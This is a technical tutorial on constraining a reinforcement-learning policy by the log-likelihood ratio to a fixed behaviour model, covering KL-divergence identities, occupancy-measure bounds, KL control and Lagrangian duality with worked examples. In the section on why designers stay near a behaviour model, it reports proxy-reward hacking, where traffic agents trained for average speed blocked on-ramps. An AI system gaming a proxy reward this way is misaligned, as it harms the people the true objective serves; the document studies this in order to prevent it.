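# The log-likelihood ratio to a behaviour model as a cost in constrained reinforcement learning

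## Policies, costs and behaviour models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts it towards actions that earned more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and a limit that the expected total cost must stay under. The cost usually measures something tangible, such as collisions or energy use, but it can also measure how far the system's behaviour has moved from that of a fixed model. In that case, the cost at each step is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the system gives its action to the probability the fixed model gives the same action. Designers of driving software, game-playing programs and language models have used measures of this kind, hoping that a system that stays close to familiar behaviour will not find bad ways of earning its reward.

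### A thermostat as a decision process

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. The state, s, is the room temperature. The action, a, is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, π(a|s). For example, one policy turns the heater on below 70° and off otherwise. The transition probabilities, which are set by the physics of the room, give the chance of each next temperature given the current temperature and the action. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

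Suppose the heater adds 2° per step, the room loses 1° per step without it, and the day starts at 65°. The obvious policy then takes the room through 65, 67, 69, 71, 70, 69, 71, and so on. The sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. The room stays in range forever from the third step onwards, so the plain sum of rewards is infinite. Discounting keeps the sum finite by multiplying the reward at step t (counting from 0) by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 10. The obvious policy misses the first two rewards, so its total is 8.1. When the policy or the room is random, the goal is to maximise the expected value of this sum, called the expected return.

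The same weights describe where a policy spends its time. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the discounted state distribution as

d_π(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s),

where the sum runs over all steps t and the factor (1−γ) makes the whole add up to 1. For the thermostat, d_π puts 0.1 on 65°, 0.09 on 67° and the remaining 0.81 on the three temperatures in range. The average reward under d_π is therefore 0.81, and dividing by 1−γ = 0.1 gives back the return of 8.1. This works for any quantity that accrues step by step: its expected discounted sum is its average under d_π and π, divided by 1−γ. Multiplying d_π(s) by π(a|s) gives the same distribution over pairs of states and actions, which the literature calls the occupancy measure.

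### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new token is always added to the end of the text. The model receives a reward for the whole response only after a special token ends it. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

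*CPGD* (2025) contrasts this token-level process with a response-level one, in which the prompt is the only state, the entire response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, at the response level. Any given response has the same probability under both descriptions, but they differ in bookkeeping, such as which token a cost is assigned to.

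Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, so that late tokens count as much as early ones. The sums stay finite without discounting because responses end. The factor 1/(1−γ) is then undefined, and the total over a response replaces it. When an agent calls tools or holds a long conversation, replies from outside also enter the state, so the model no longer determines the next state by itself.

### A limit is not a fixed penalty

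In the definition Achiam and colleagues use, a constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions and a limit for each. A policy is feasible if its expected discounted sum of costs stays within the limit, here B, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Suppose the thermostat incurs a cost of 1 for each step with the heater on. The obvious policy then has a discounted cost of about 4.9, so it is feasible if B = 5 but not if B = 4. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) points out that under constraints the best feasible policy may have to choose some actions at random.

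The common alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward, with a fixed weight, and maximise the difference. This is sometimes equivalent to setting a constraint. For convex problems, a suitable weight makes the constrained solution a solution of the weighted problem too, though nobody knows that weight in advance. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small non-convex example in which no weight works. Suppose the aim is to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90°, with sin x at most, say, 0.5. The answer is 30°. The weighted version has no limit on sin x and minimises cos x + c sin x instead. This sum is concave over the range, so its minimum is always at one of the ends and never at 30°. For any c below 1 the minimum is at 90°, where sin x is twice the limit. For any c above 1 it is at 0°, where sin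 x is well below the limit but cos x is at its largest. At c = 1 the two ends tie.

Even where good weights exist, finding them can take many training runs. Roy and colleagues trained an agent in a game-like arena to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty weight. With the marker and lava requirements together, two of 49 combinations produced a policy that met both and still did the main task well. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. Lagrangian methods keep the weight but adjust it during training, raising the multiplier λ while the cost exceeds B and lowering it when the cost is below B.

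B is still hard to choose. Roy and colleagues say that limits are hard to set by intuition, and mention earlier work that needed an unconstrained training run to find the typical range of the costs. They use costs that are either 0 or 1, so that the limit can be understood as a frequency. A limit on a cost made of log-probabilities has no such intuitive meaning. Closeness to another model may also not be a requirement at all. Ramirez and colleagues confine their argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for softer preferences. A penalty is enough for a designer who wants closeness only to steady the training, but a designer whose safety argument depends on closeness needs to be able to specify how close the policy must be and check that it is.

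### KL divergence

The standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

which is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two when P generates the outcomes. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An outcome that P makes e times as likely as Q does, about 2.72 times, has a log-ratio of 1 nat.

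Take the thermostat at 69°. Suppose an old controller, π_b, turns the heater on with probability 0.99 and off with probability 0.01, while a new policy, π, does each half the time. Then

KL(π‖π_b) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614 nats.

Nearly all of it comes from "off", the action that the old controller hardly ever takes. Swapping the two gives

KL(π_b‖π) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637 nats.

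The order therefore matters, especially when one policy never takes an action that the other sometimes takes. If the new policy always turns the heater on, KL(π‖π_b) is only 0.01 nats, because the old controller rarely turns it off. KL(π_b‖π) is infinite, because the old controller sometimes turns the heater off and the new policy never does. Conversely, if the old controller never turned the heater off, any policy that sometimes did would have an infinite KL(π‖π_b). A model's support is the set of actions to which it gives non-zero probability, and KL(π‖π_b) is finite only if the policy takes only actions in the support of π_b.

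This is why KL(π‖π_b), which the machine-learning literature calls the reverse KL, appeals to people worried about safety. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, observe that it is large when the policy favours an action to which the behaviour model gives a tiny probability, even where simpler measures of difference are small. They also interpret it in terms of an observer who sees the actions and tries to tell which of the two models produced them. If the policy did, the divergence is the expected amount of evidence the observer gets for the policy. At 1.614 nats, one action multiplies the odds in favour of the policy by a geometric average of about 5.

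Papers differ in the order in which they put the two models in the KL divergence. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* (2019), which trains a "student" policy under a KL limit to a "teacher", considers both orders. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a study of simulated driving, uses KL(π_b‖π) as the penalty, averaged over the states that the trained policy visits. The order of the models and the choice of states to average over are separate decisions. From here on, "KL divergence" means KL(π‖π_b), in nats, with states weighted by d_π, unless stated otherwise.

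### Where behaviour models come from

The behaviour model, π_b, is the fixed model that the policy is compared with. Papers also call it the base, reference, baseline, anchor or teacher policy. It must give a probability for every action the policy takes, which a log of past behaviour cannot do.

One way to get such probabilities is to train a model to imitate the log. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) trains one on only 200 recorded traffic scenarios of 90 time steps each, or about 30 minutes of driving. The model matched the recorded actions 97–99% of the time and then served as the reference for reinforcement learning. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that the training of AlphaStar, an earlier system that plays StarCraft II, included a KL penalty for straying from a policy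 learned through supervised learning, partly to preserve the variety of its strategies.

Sometimes a working controller already exists, and no imitation is necessary. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) limit the discounted sum of KL divergences from the old policy. Because they do not assume that the old policy is safe, they express safety through a separate limit on a safety cost. They use the divergence limit to aid learning, starting with a tight limit and loosening it when the safety cost rises or the reward falls.

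For language models, the behaviour model is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, this is most often the version already trained to follow instructions, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. It is easy to obtain because training starts from it, which also makes the divergence zero at the first step.

Two other policies in the same algorithms are easy to confuse with the behaviour model π_b. The first is the policy that generates the data, which often differs slightly from the one being updated. Han and Hu address how to correct for this mismatch. The second is the previous policy, which many algorithms use as the reference for a trust region, a limit on how far a single update may move the policy. This reference moves along with the policy, so many small updates can take the policy far from where it started, whereas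 π_b stays fixed.

### Why designers want to stay near it

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a formula or learned score that approximates it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate a flow of human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, because higher speeds and shorter journeys go together in ordinary traffic. Cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, which raised the average speed by letting highway traffic move faster but left drivers on the ramps unable to finish their journeys. On the true measure, where higher is better, the trained cars scored −57,380, compared with −2,280 for a standard model of human driving.

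Laidlaw and colleagues build their definitions on cases like this. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the behaviour model visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the behaviour model did. The behaviour model therefore defines both the region where the proxy is somewhat reliable and the true reward that the trained policy must not fall below. A later paper on the same problem, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), keeps both definitions.

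A policy that stays close to the behaviour model will mostly meet situations in which the proxy still works. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so a policy that does so has left the region where speed was a good guide to journey time. However, the best policy by the true measure may also lie outside that region, and Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping a policy close to a behaviour model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

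The argument also depends on the behaviour model being tolerable, because a policy that stays close to a careless driver will drive carelessly. Cohen and colleagues call a policy "trusted" only in the sense that it can be trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. Yang and colleagues do not assume even that.

The full problem is to maximise the expected proxy reward while keeping the expected discounted sum of log π(a|s) − log π_b(a|s) at or below B. This expected sum equals the KL divergence divided by 1−γ. Copying π_b exactly makes the sum zero, so π_b is feasible whenever B is at least zero. It is much less clear how far a policy whose sum reaches B can depart from π_b's behaviour, and whether a policy that stays close in this sense is safe.

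## The log-ratio cost and why its expected sum is a scaled KL divergence

The log-ratio cost compares the probabilities that the two models give to the action the policy took:

c(s, a) = −log[ π_b(a|s) / π(a|s) ] = log π(a|s) − log π_b(a|s).

The cost c is positive when the policy makes the action more likely than the behaviour model does, negative when the policy makes it less likely, and zero when both give it the same probability. The sign is easy to get wrong because some papers write the term as a bonus. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds log(π_b/π) to the reward, which is the same as subtracting c. If that expression were used as the cost in a constraint, its expected sum would never rise above zero. Every policy would then satisfy any limit B of zero or more, and policies further from the behaviour model would satisfy it by a wider margin.

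### The identity, line by line

With the right sign, the expected discounted sum of costs is

E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] = (1/(1−γ)) Σ d_π(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π_b(·|s)),

where E is the average over runs of the policy, the sum on the left runs over steps, the sum on the right runs over states, and π(·|s) is the policy's whole distribution over actions in state s.

The proof starts with a single step t. The policy is in state s with probability P(s_t = s) and then takes action a with probability π(a|s), so the expected cost at that step is

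E[ c(s_t, a_t) ] = Σ_s P(s_t = s) Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) ).

The inner sum is the definition of KL(π(·|s)‖π_b(·|s)), or KL(s) for short. It takes this form only because the policy itself chooses the actions. Averaging the same log-ratio over some other model's actions would not give a KL divergence. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up the steps gives

E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] = Σ_t γ^t Σ_s P(s_t = s) KL(s)

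= Σ_s [ Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s) ] KL(s)

= Σ_s [ d_π(s) / (1−γ) ] KL(s).

The second line swaps the order of the two sums, which is valid because every KL(s) is nonnegative. The third line uses the definition of d_π as (1−γ) times the bracketed term in the second line.

The first line also moves an average inside an infinite sum whose terms can be negative. This step is valid because the negative costs are small enough on average. If the policy takes negative-cost actions with total probability p in some state, those actions lower the average cost there by at most −p log p, which never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37 nats. The discounted sum therefore always has a well-defined expected value, though it may be infinite.

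Moulin and Neu (2023), in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*, call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon and the average of KL(s) under d_π the conditional relative entropy. The expected total cost is the product of the two. Below, "per-step average" means the conditional relative entropy, and "total" means the expected discounted sum.

### A worked example

Take an environment with one state and two actions. The behaviour model chooses the first action with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, the policy chooses each half the time, and γ = 0.9. The two possible costs are

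log(0.5/0.9) = −0.588 and log(0.5/0.1) = +1.609.

Their average is 0.511 nats, which is the KL divergence. Dividing by 1−γ = 0.1 gives a total of 5.11 nats.

Half of all steps in this example have a negative cost. A run's total would be −5.88 if the policy took the first action every time, and +16.09 if it took the second action every time. The standard deviation of a run's total is about 2.5 nats, half the mean, so a few runs give an unreliable estimate of the expected value.

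The expected cost is non-negative in every state, so a policy cannot offset a positive expected cost in some states with a negative one in others. It can only copy π_b in some states, which makes the expected cost there zero and leaves more of the limit for the rest.

### Whole trajectories

For an episode that ends after a fixed number of steps, with γ = 1, the sum of costs has a second meaning. The probability that the policy produces a particular trajectory τ is

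P_π(τ) = p(s_0) × π(a_0|s_0) × p(s_1|s_0, a_0) × π(a_1|s_1) × p(s_2|s_1, a_1) × …

The behaviour model's probability for the same trajectory, P_b(τ), has π_b in place of π and is otherwise identical. In the ratio of the two, the starting probability and every transition probability cancel, which leaves

log( P_π(τ) / P_b(τ) ) = Σ log( π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t) ) = Σ c(s_t, a_t).

Averaging over the policy's trajectories turns the left side into KL(P_π‖P_b), so the expected sum of costs is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over entire trajectories. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves this as a lemma, and *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives it for systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. In the one-state example, an episode of two steps has four possible trajectories. The policy gives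 each a probability of 0.25, and the behaviour model gives them 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The divergence is 1.02 nats, twice the divergence for one step.

Because the transition probabilities cancel, computing the cost doesn't require knowing them. The physics of a robot's surroundings or a human's replies in a conversation can be arbitrarily complex, provided that they respond in the same way to both models. When a language model writes a single response, the token costs add up to the log-ratio for the whole response.

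### Trajectories that stop at random

This reading fails when the process never ends. Each step of the one-state example adds 0.511 nats, so the divergence between infinite trajectories is infinite. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* starts from an undiscounted trajectory divergence and arrives at a sum in which each log-ratio is multiplied by γ^t, but cancelling the transition probabilities does not produce that factor.

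A random stopping time does. Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv (2025), in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, let the process end after each action with probability 1−γ, whatever has happened so far. If H is the last step, then

Pr(H = h) = (1−γ)γ^h and Pr(H ≥ t) = γ^t.

The stopping probabilities are the same for both models, so they cancel in the ratio just as the transition probabilities do. The log-ratio for a stopped trajectory is the undiscounted sum of its costs from step 0 to step H. The cost at step t is included only if the process lasts until step t, which happens with probability γ^t regardless of the actions. The expected sum is therefore the discounted total, Σ γ^t E[c(s_t, a_t)].

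Sanokowski and colleagues compare the policy with a distribution that favours trajectories with high reward, which leaves a normalising constant. If π_b replaces that distribution, both distributions already sum to 1, so the equality is exact. At γ = 0.9 a trajectory has ten actions on average, each with an expected log-ratio of 0.511, so the expected sum is again 5.11. Cohen and colleagues imagine an observer who tries to tell the two models apart. For this observer, one stopped trajectory multiplies the odds in favour of the policy by a geometric mean of about 165.

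Some algorithms do stop this way. The one Moulin and Neu propose returns the system to a random starting state with probability 1−γ at every step. A deployed system usually doesn't stop at random like this, and what it does late in a long run adds little to the discounted total. Over 1,000 steps of the one-state example, the divergence between the two models' trajectories grows to 511 nats, while the discounted total stays at 5.11.

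### A bound on where the policy spends its time

Designers often care more about which situations a policy gets into and what it does there than about single choices. The occupancy measure, μ_π(s, a) = d_π(s) π(a|s), describes both. A short proof using random stopping shows that the total cost limits how far μ_π can be from μ_b, the behaviour model's occupancy measure.

The weights (1−γ)γ^h in the stopping rule are the same as those in the definition of d_π, so the final state and action before the stop have exactly the distribution μ_π. Suppose that one observer sees a whole stopped trajectory and another sees only its last state and action. The second observer has less to go on. The data-processing inequality is the general form of this statement: discarding part of the data never increases a KL divergence. Sanokowski and colleagues derive it from the chain rule. If X is the part that the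 observer keeps and Z the part that the observer discards, then

KL for (X, Z) together = KL for X + average KL for Z given X,

and the last term cannot be negative. Taking X to be the final state and action gives

KL(μ_π‖μ_b) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) Σ d_π(s) KL(s),

whose right side is the total cost. Moulin and Neu use this inequality to show that occupancy measures change slowly when an algorithm changes its policy slowly.

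The per-step average, without the factor 1/(1−γ), is not an upper bound. The chain rule shows that it is a lower one. Splitting the occupancy measure into a state and an action given that state yields

KL(μ_π‖μ_b) = KL(d_π‖d_b) + Σ d_π(s) KL(s),

where d_b is the discounted state distribution of the behaviour model. The divergence between occupancy measures therefore lies somewhere between the per-step average and the total. In the one-state example both models spend all their time in the same place, so the first term is zero and the divergence equals the per-step average, 0.511.

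A different example comes close to the upper bound. A car in its lane can keep straight or swerve into a ditch, where it stays for good and both models behave identically. The behaviour model swerves once in 10,000 steps, the policy swerves once in 100, and γ = 0.99. KL(s) is 0.036 nats in the lane and zero in the ditch. The average cost per step is 0.018 nats, so a designer monitoring it would see almost nothing wrong, yet the policy spends 50% of its discounted time in the ditch and the behaviour model 1%. The divergence between the occupancy measures is 1.63 nats, about 90 times the per-step average and close to its upper bound, the total cost of 1.82 nats.

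A high total cost does not guarantee that two policies visit different states. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves a similar upper bound, also with the factor 1/(1−γ), on how much two occupancy measures differ. It then shows that different policies can have identical state distributions. If every action leads to the same next-state probabilities, all policies visit the same states equally often. A high total cost can therefore come from harmless variation, such as a change in wording that has no effect on anything that follows.

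The per-step average has a geometric meaning too. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) shows that it is a Bregman divergence between occupancy measures, which means the gap between a convex function and its tangent. The function here is

ψ(μ) = Σ μ(s, a) log π_μ(a|s),

where π_μ is the policy that μ implies. Its slope in the direction of μ(s, a) is log π_μ(a|s). Extending the tangent from μ_b to μ_π gives Σ μ_π(s, a) log π_b(a|s), and subtracting this from ψ(μ_π) leaves the average of log π − log π_b under the policy. The proof assumes that every state has some chance of being the starting state and that the behaviour model gives every action some probability. As a consequence, the cost is a convex function of the occupancy measure. The expected return is a linear function of the same variable, which makes the constrained problem much more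 tractable in terms of μ than in terms of π.

### Actions the behaviour model never takes

If the policy ever takes an action outside the support of π_b, both sides of the identity are infinite. The identity still holds, but no finite B permits such a policy.

This makes a deterministic behaviour model useful as a reference only for exact copying. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* assumes that the student policy never takes an action to which the teacher gives zero probability, and mentions mixing a little noise into the teacher as an alternative. The noise makes the cost of such an action finite. If it gives the action a probability of one in a million, a policy that takes the action with certainty incurs a cost of 13.8 nats. At γ = 0.9, the same action taken ten steps later adds only 4.8 nats to the discounted sum. Neural networks that choose among a finite set of actions normally end in a softmax,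 which gives every action nonzero probability and so keeps the cost finite.

For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, probability densities replace probabilities. A policy that always picks one exact angle has an infinite cost relative to any ordinary density, so it has to keep some randomness.

### Reversing the divergence

KL(π_b‖π) is the average of log(π_b/π) over actions sampled from the behaviour model. Averaging the same log-ratio over the policy's actions gives −KL(π‖π_b) instead. To compute KL(π_b‖π), a training algorithm has to sum over all the actions in each state, sample extra actions from π_b, or reweight the policy's actions by π_b/π.

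Reversing the divergence over whole trajectories means that the states, as well as the actions, come from the behaviour model's runs. The divergence then does not measure how the policy acts in states that only the policy reaches. Weighting states by d_π and reversing only the order of the models in each state avoids that problem, but the result is no longer a divergence between trajectory distributions.

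The two orders treat new actions differently. Suppose a policy puts 10% of its probability on an action outside the support of π_b and scales π_b by 0.9 elsewhere. Then KL(π_b‖π) is log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, however harmful the new action is, while KL(π‖π_b) is infinite. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* uses the reversed order, KL(π_b‖π), in its experiments so that the student can take actions the teacher does not. A designer who relies on the behaviour model to rule out bad actions needs the original order, KL(π‖π_b).

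### Leaving out the policy's entropy

Another variant drops the log π(a|s) term from the log-ratio and uses −log π_b(a|s) as the cost. The average of this cost over the policy's actions is the cross-entropy. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* writes the KL divergence as the cross-entropy minus the policy's entropy, which is the average of −log π(a|s) and measures how random the policy is. In the one-state example, the cross-entropy is 1.204 nats and the policy's entropy is 0.693 nats, so the KL divergence is 0.511 nats, as before.

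*Regularized Soft Actor-Critic for Behavior Transfer Learning* (Tan, Tian and Denoyer, 2022) uses this variant for video-game characters that should complete a mission in a demonstrated style. The constraint requires the average of log π_b to stay above a threshold, and the objective adds the policy's entropy as a separate bonus. The table gives discounted totals in nats for four policies in the one-state example, with π_b = (0.9, 0.1) and γ = 0.9.

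| Policy | Log-ratio cost, KL(π‖π_b) | Reversed, KL(π_b‖π) | −log π_b only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), a copy of π_b | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5.11 | 3.68 | 12.04 |
| (1, 0), always the first action | 1.05 | infinite | 1.05 |
| (0, 1), always the second action | 23.03 | infinite | 23.03 |

Under the cross-entropy cost, a perfect copy of the behaviour model has a total of 3.25, and a policy that always takes the most likely action has a total of 1.05. Any limit below 3.25 therefore excludes the behaviour model. The policy with the lowest total imitates the most common behaviour and drops the rest, so this variant suits a designer who wants typical behaviour more than one who wants the full range. Limiting the cross-entropy still limits the KL divergence when actions are discrete, because entropy is then never negative and the cross-entropy is at least as large as the divergence.

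That fallback fails for continuous actions, where the entropy of a density can be negative. The cross-entropy also depends on the choice of units. Measuring a steering angle in degrees instead of radians adds log(180/3.14), or about 4.05, to every −log π_b. The log-ratio cost does not change, because both log-densities shift by the same amount.

The weight on the entropy bonus decides how close the method of Tan and colleagues comes to the log-ratio cost. With a weight of α on the entropy and β on the cross-entropy, they find that the best policy is proportional to

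π_b(a|s)^(β/α) × exp( Q(s, a)/α ),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a, including the later entropy and cross-entropy terms. If α and β are equal, the two terms combine into a penalty of β times the KL divergence. If β is twice α, the formula squares the behaviour model's probabilities before normalising, which turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.988, 0.012). Because β is a multiplier that training adjusts, the effective behaviour model becomes sharper or flatter as training goes on.

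At the other extreme, the behaviour model π_b is uniform over n actions. The KL divergence is then log n minus the policy's entropy, so an upper limit on the divergence sets a lower limit on the entropy. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes this equivalence between uniform reference models and maximum-entropy problems. Such a constraint keeps the policy random but does not keep it close to any behaviour a designer has reason to trust.

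### KL control

The log-ratio cost entered control theory as a way to make problems easier to solve. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considers a system that moves randomly between states when uncontrolled. A controller can rescale the probability of moving from state i to state j from p_ij to p_ij exp(u_j), so u_j is the log-ratio of the controlled probability to the uncontrolled one. The control cost is the average of u_j under the controlled probabilities, which is a KL divergence. Todorov describes u_j as the controller's cost for a transition, or its gain if u_j is negative.

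The benefit is mathematical. The best controlled probability turns out to be proportional to p_ij exp(−v(j)), where v(j) is the lowest expected future cost from state j. Writing z = exp(−v) then turns the equation for the optimal costs into a linear one,

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ p_ij z(j),

where q(i) is the cost of being in state i. Standard methods for linear equations can solve it, with no search over actions. The supplement to Todorov (2009), *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, treats the discounted case as well, where z(j) on the right becomes z(j)^γ and the equation is no longer linear. It also states the support condition: a transition that is impossible without control must remain impossible with it. In this setting the condition expresses physics, because it stops the controller from jumping straight to the goal.

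Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, applied the divergence to whole trajectories instead of single transitions. Their cost at each step is the log-ratio plus an arbitrary state cost, and they show that the expected total over a finite horizon is the trajectory divergence plus the expected state costs. Pavlichin, Quek and Weissman (2019), in *Minimum Power to Maintain a Nonequilibrium Distribution of a Markov Chain*, related the same log-ratio to physical work and power. The KL divergence is proportional to a lower bound on the work needed to push a system away from equilibrium, and its average per step is a lower bound on the power needed to hold the system there. They weight states by the controlled system's long-run visit frequencies, which d_π approaches as γ goes to 1 if the system converges to a stationary distribution.

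Todorov's controller chooses the probabilities of next states, whereas a policy chooses actions. The two are equivalent when each action leads to one particular next state, as in text generation. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* starts from mazes with this property and applies the cost to a decision policy, measured against a default policy.

The equivalence fails when the environment is itself random. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, illustrate the problem with a car that has to reach a parking spot on a hill in wind and rain. A controller that could rescale every transition probability would reduce its costs partly by changing the weather. Bušić and Meyn therefore split the state into a part that the decision rule influences and a part that nature determines, and hold nature's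 probabilities fixed. Those probabilities cancel in the log-ratio, leaving the KL divergence between the controller's randomised decision rule π and a nominal rule π_b. This divergence is the expected value of c in each state.

Bušić and Meyn credit Todorov with introducing the technique in 2007, though they say a similar model had appeared earlier without the complete solution. Pavlichin and colleagues also credit Todorov with KL control. Todorov's work and Bušić and Meyn's both include the divergence in the objective, where enough reward can outweigh any amount of it. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* and the work of Yang and colleagues constrain the divergence instead.

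## Optimising under a cost that changes with the policy

An ordinary cost is a fixed function of state and action, so a collision has the same cost whichever policy causes it. The log-ratio cost contains log π(a|s), so updating the policy also changes the cost of each action. In the one-state example, the second action has a cost of 1.61 nats under a policy that takes it half the time and 2.30 nats under a policy that always takes it. Most of the theory of constrained reinforcement learning assumes fixed, bounded costs. Much of it still holds for the log-ratio cost, which is in one respect easier to handle than a fixed cost, but the guarantees for individual updates are weaker.

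### The Lagrangian and strong duality

Let J(π) be the expected return and C(π) the expected discounted sum of log-ratio costs. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − B).

For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies. D(λ) is never below the return of the best feasible policy, because the maximum includes that policy, whose cost term cannot lower L. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises D(λ). The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best feasible return, and strong duality means that the gap is zero.

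Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove strong duality for fixed, bounded rewards and costs in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. Their proof uses the occupancy measure μ, in which return and cost are both linear. They say their theorems do not cover limits on the divergence between policies, but that it would not be surprising if the theorems could be adapted. The adaptation is short for the log-ratio cost because the total cost is convex in μ, as its link to a Bregman divergence showed. A mixture of two occupancy measures therefore has a cost no greater than the weighted average of their costs. In the one-state example, π_b has a cost of 0 and a policy that always takes the second action has a cost of 23.03. An equal mixture of the two has a cost of 6.26, compared with an average of 11.5.

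Let P(B) be the best return achievable with cost at most B. If we average the optimal occupancy measures for two limits, B₁ and B₂, some policy has that average as its occupancy measure. That policy's return is the average of P(B₁) and P(B₂), and its cost is at most the average of B₁ and B₂, so P is concave. Paternain and colleagues get an equality for the cost at this step, but the proof needs only the inequality.

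The other requirement is Slater's condition, which holds when some policy has a total cost strictly below the limit B. The behaviour model has a total cost of zero, so it meets the condition for any B above 0. With an ordinary safety cost, designers may have to search for such a policy, but here they have one before training begins.

Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove strong duality for convex constraints on μ in general. One of their examples limits the distance from a known safe policy. They also show that the best multiplier is at most the gain in return over a strictly feasible policy, divided by that policy's slack. With π_b as the strictly feasible policy, this gives

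λ* ≤ (J* − J(π_b)) / B,

where J* is the best feasible return. A tight limit may therefore need a large multiplier.

In the one-state example, let the first action earn a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is ten times the probability of the second action. The best return is 1 at B = 0, 2.57 at B = 1 and 3.94 at B = 3, and it reaches 10 only at B = 23.03. The first nat of divergence adds 1.57 to the best return, and the fourth adds about 0.53. The best multiplier λ* is the slope of the best return plotted against B, the extra return per extra nat.

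### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

For a fixed λ, the term λB is a constant, and the rest of the Lagrangian is an ordinary sum of rewards in which each step earns r − λc. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s, including the λ-weighted costs of later steps but not the cost of a itself. In each state, the policy should maximise

Σ π(a|s) [ Q(s, a) − λ log( π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) ) ].

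Define the candidate

π_λ(a|s) = π_b(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/λ ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective turns the sum into

λ log Z(s) − λ KL(π(·|s)‖π_λ(·|s)).

The first term does not depend on π in that state, and the second is largest when π equals π_λ. So the best policy is the behaviour model reweighted by exp(Q/λ). This policy stays close to π_b when λ is large and concentrates on the best actions when λ is small. It never takes an action outside the support of π_b.

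In the one-state example, the future is the same after either action, so only the immediate reward affects the weights. At λ = 0.5 the second action gets a weight of 0.1 × e² = 0.739 and the first keeps its weight of 0.9, which gives the second a probability of 0.451.

| λ | Probability of the second action | Total cost, nats | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 0.566 | 0.394 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
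| 0.5 | 0.451 | 4.08 | 4.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.858 | 15.84 | 8.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 22.98 | 10.00 |

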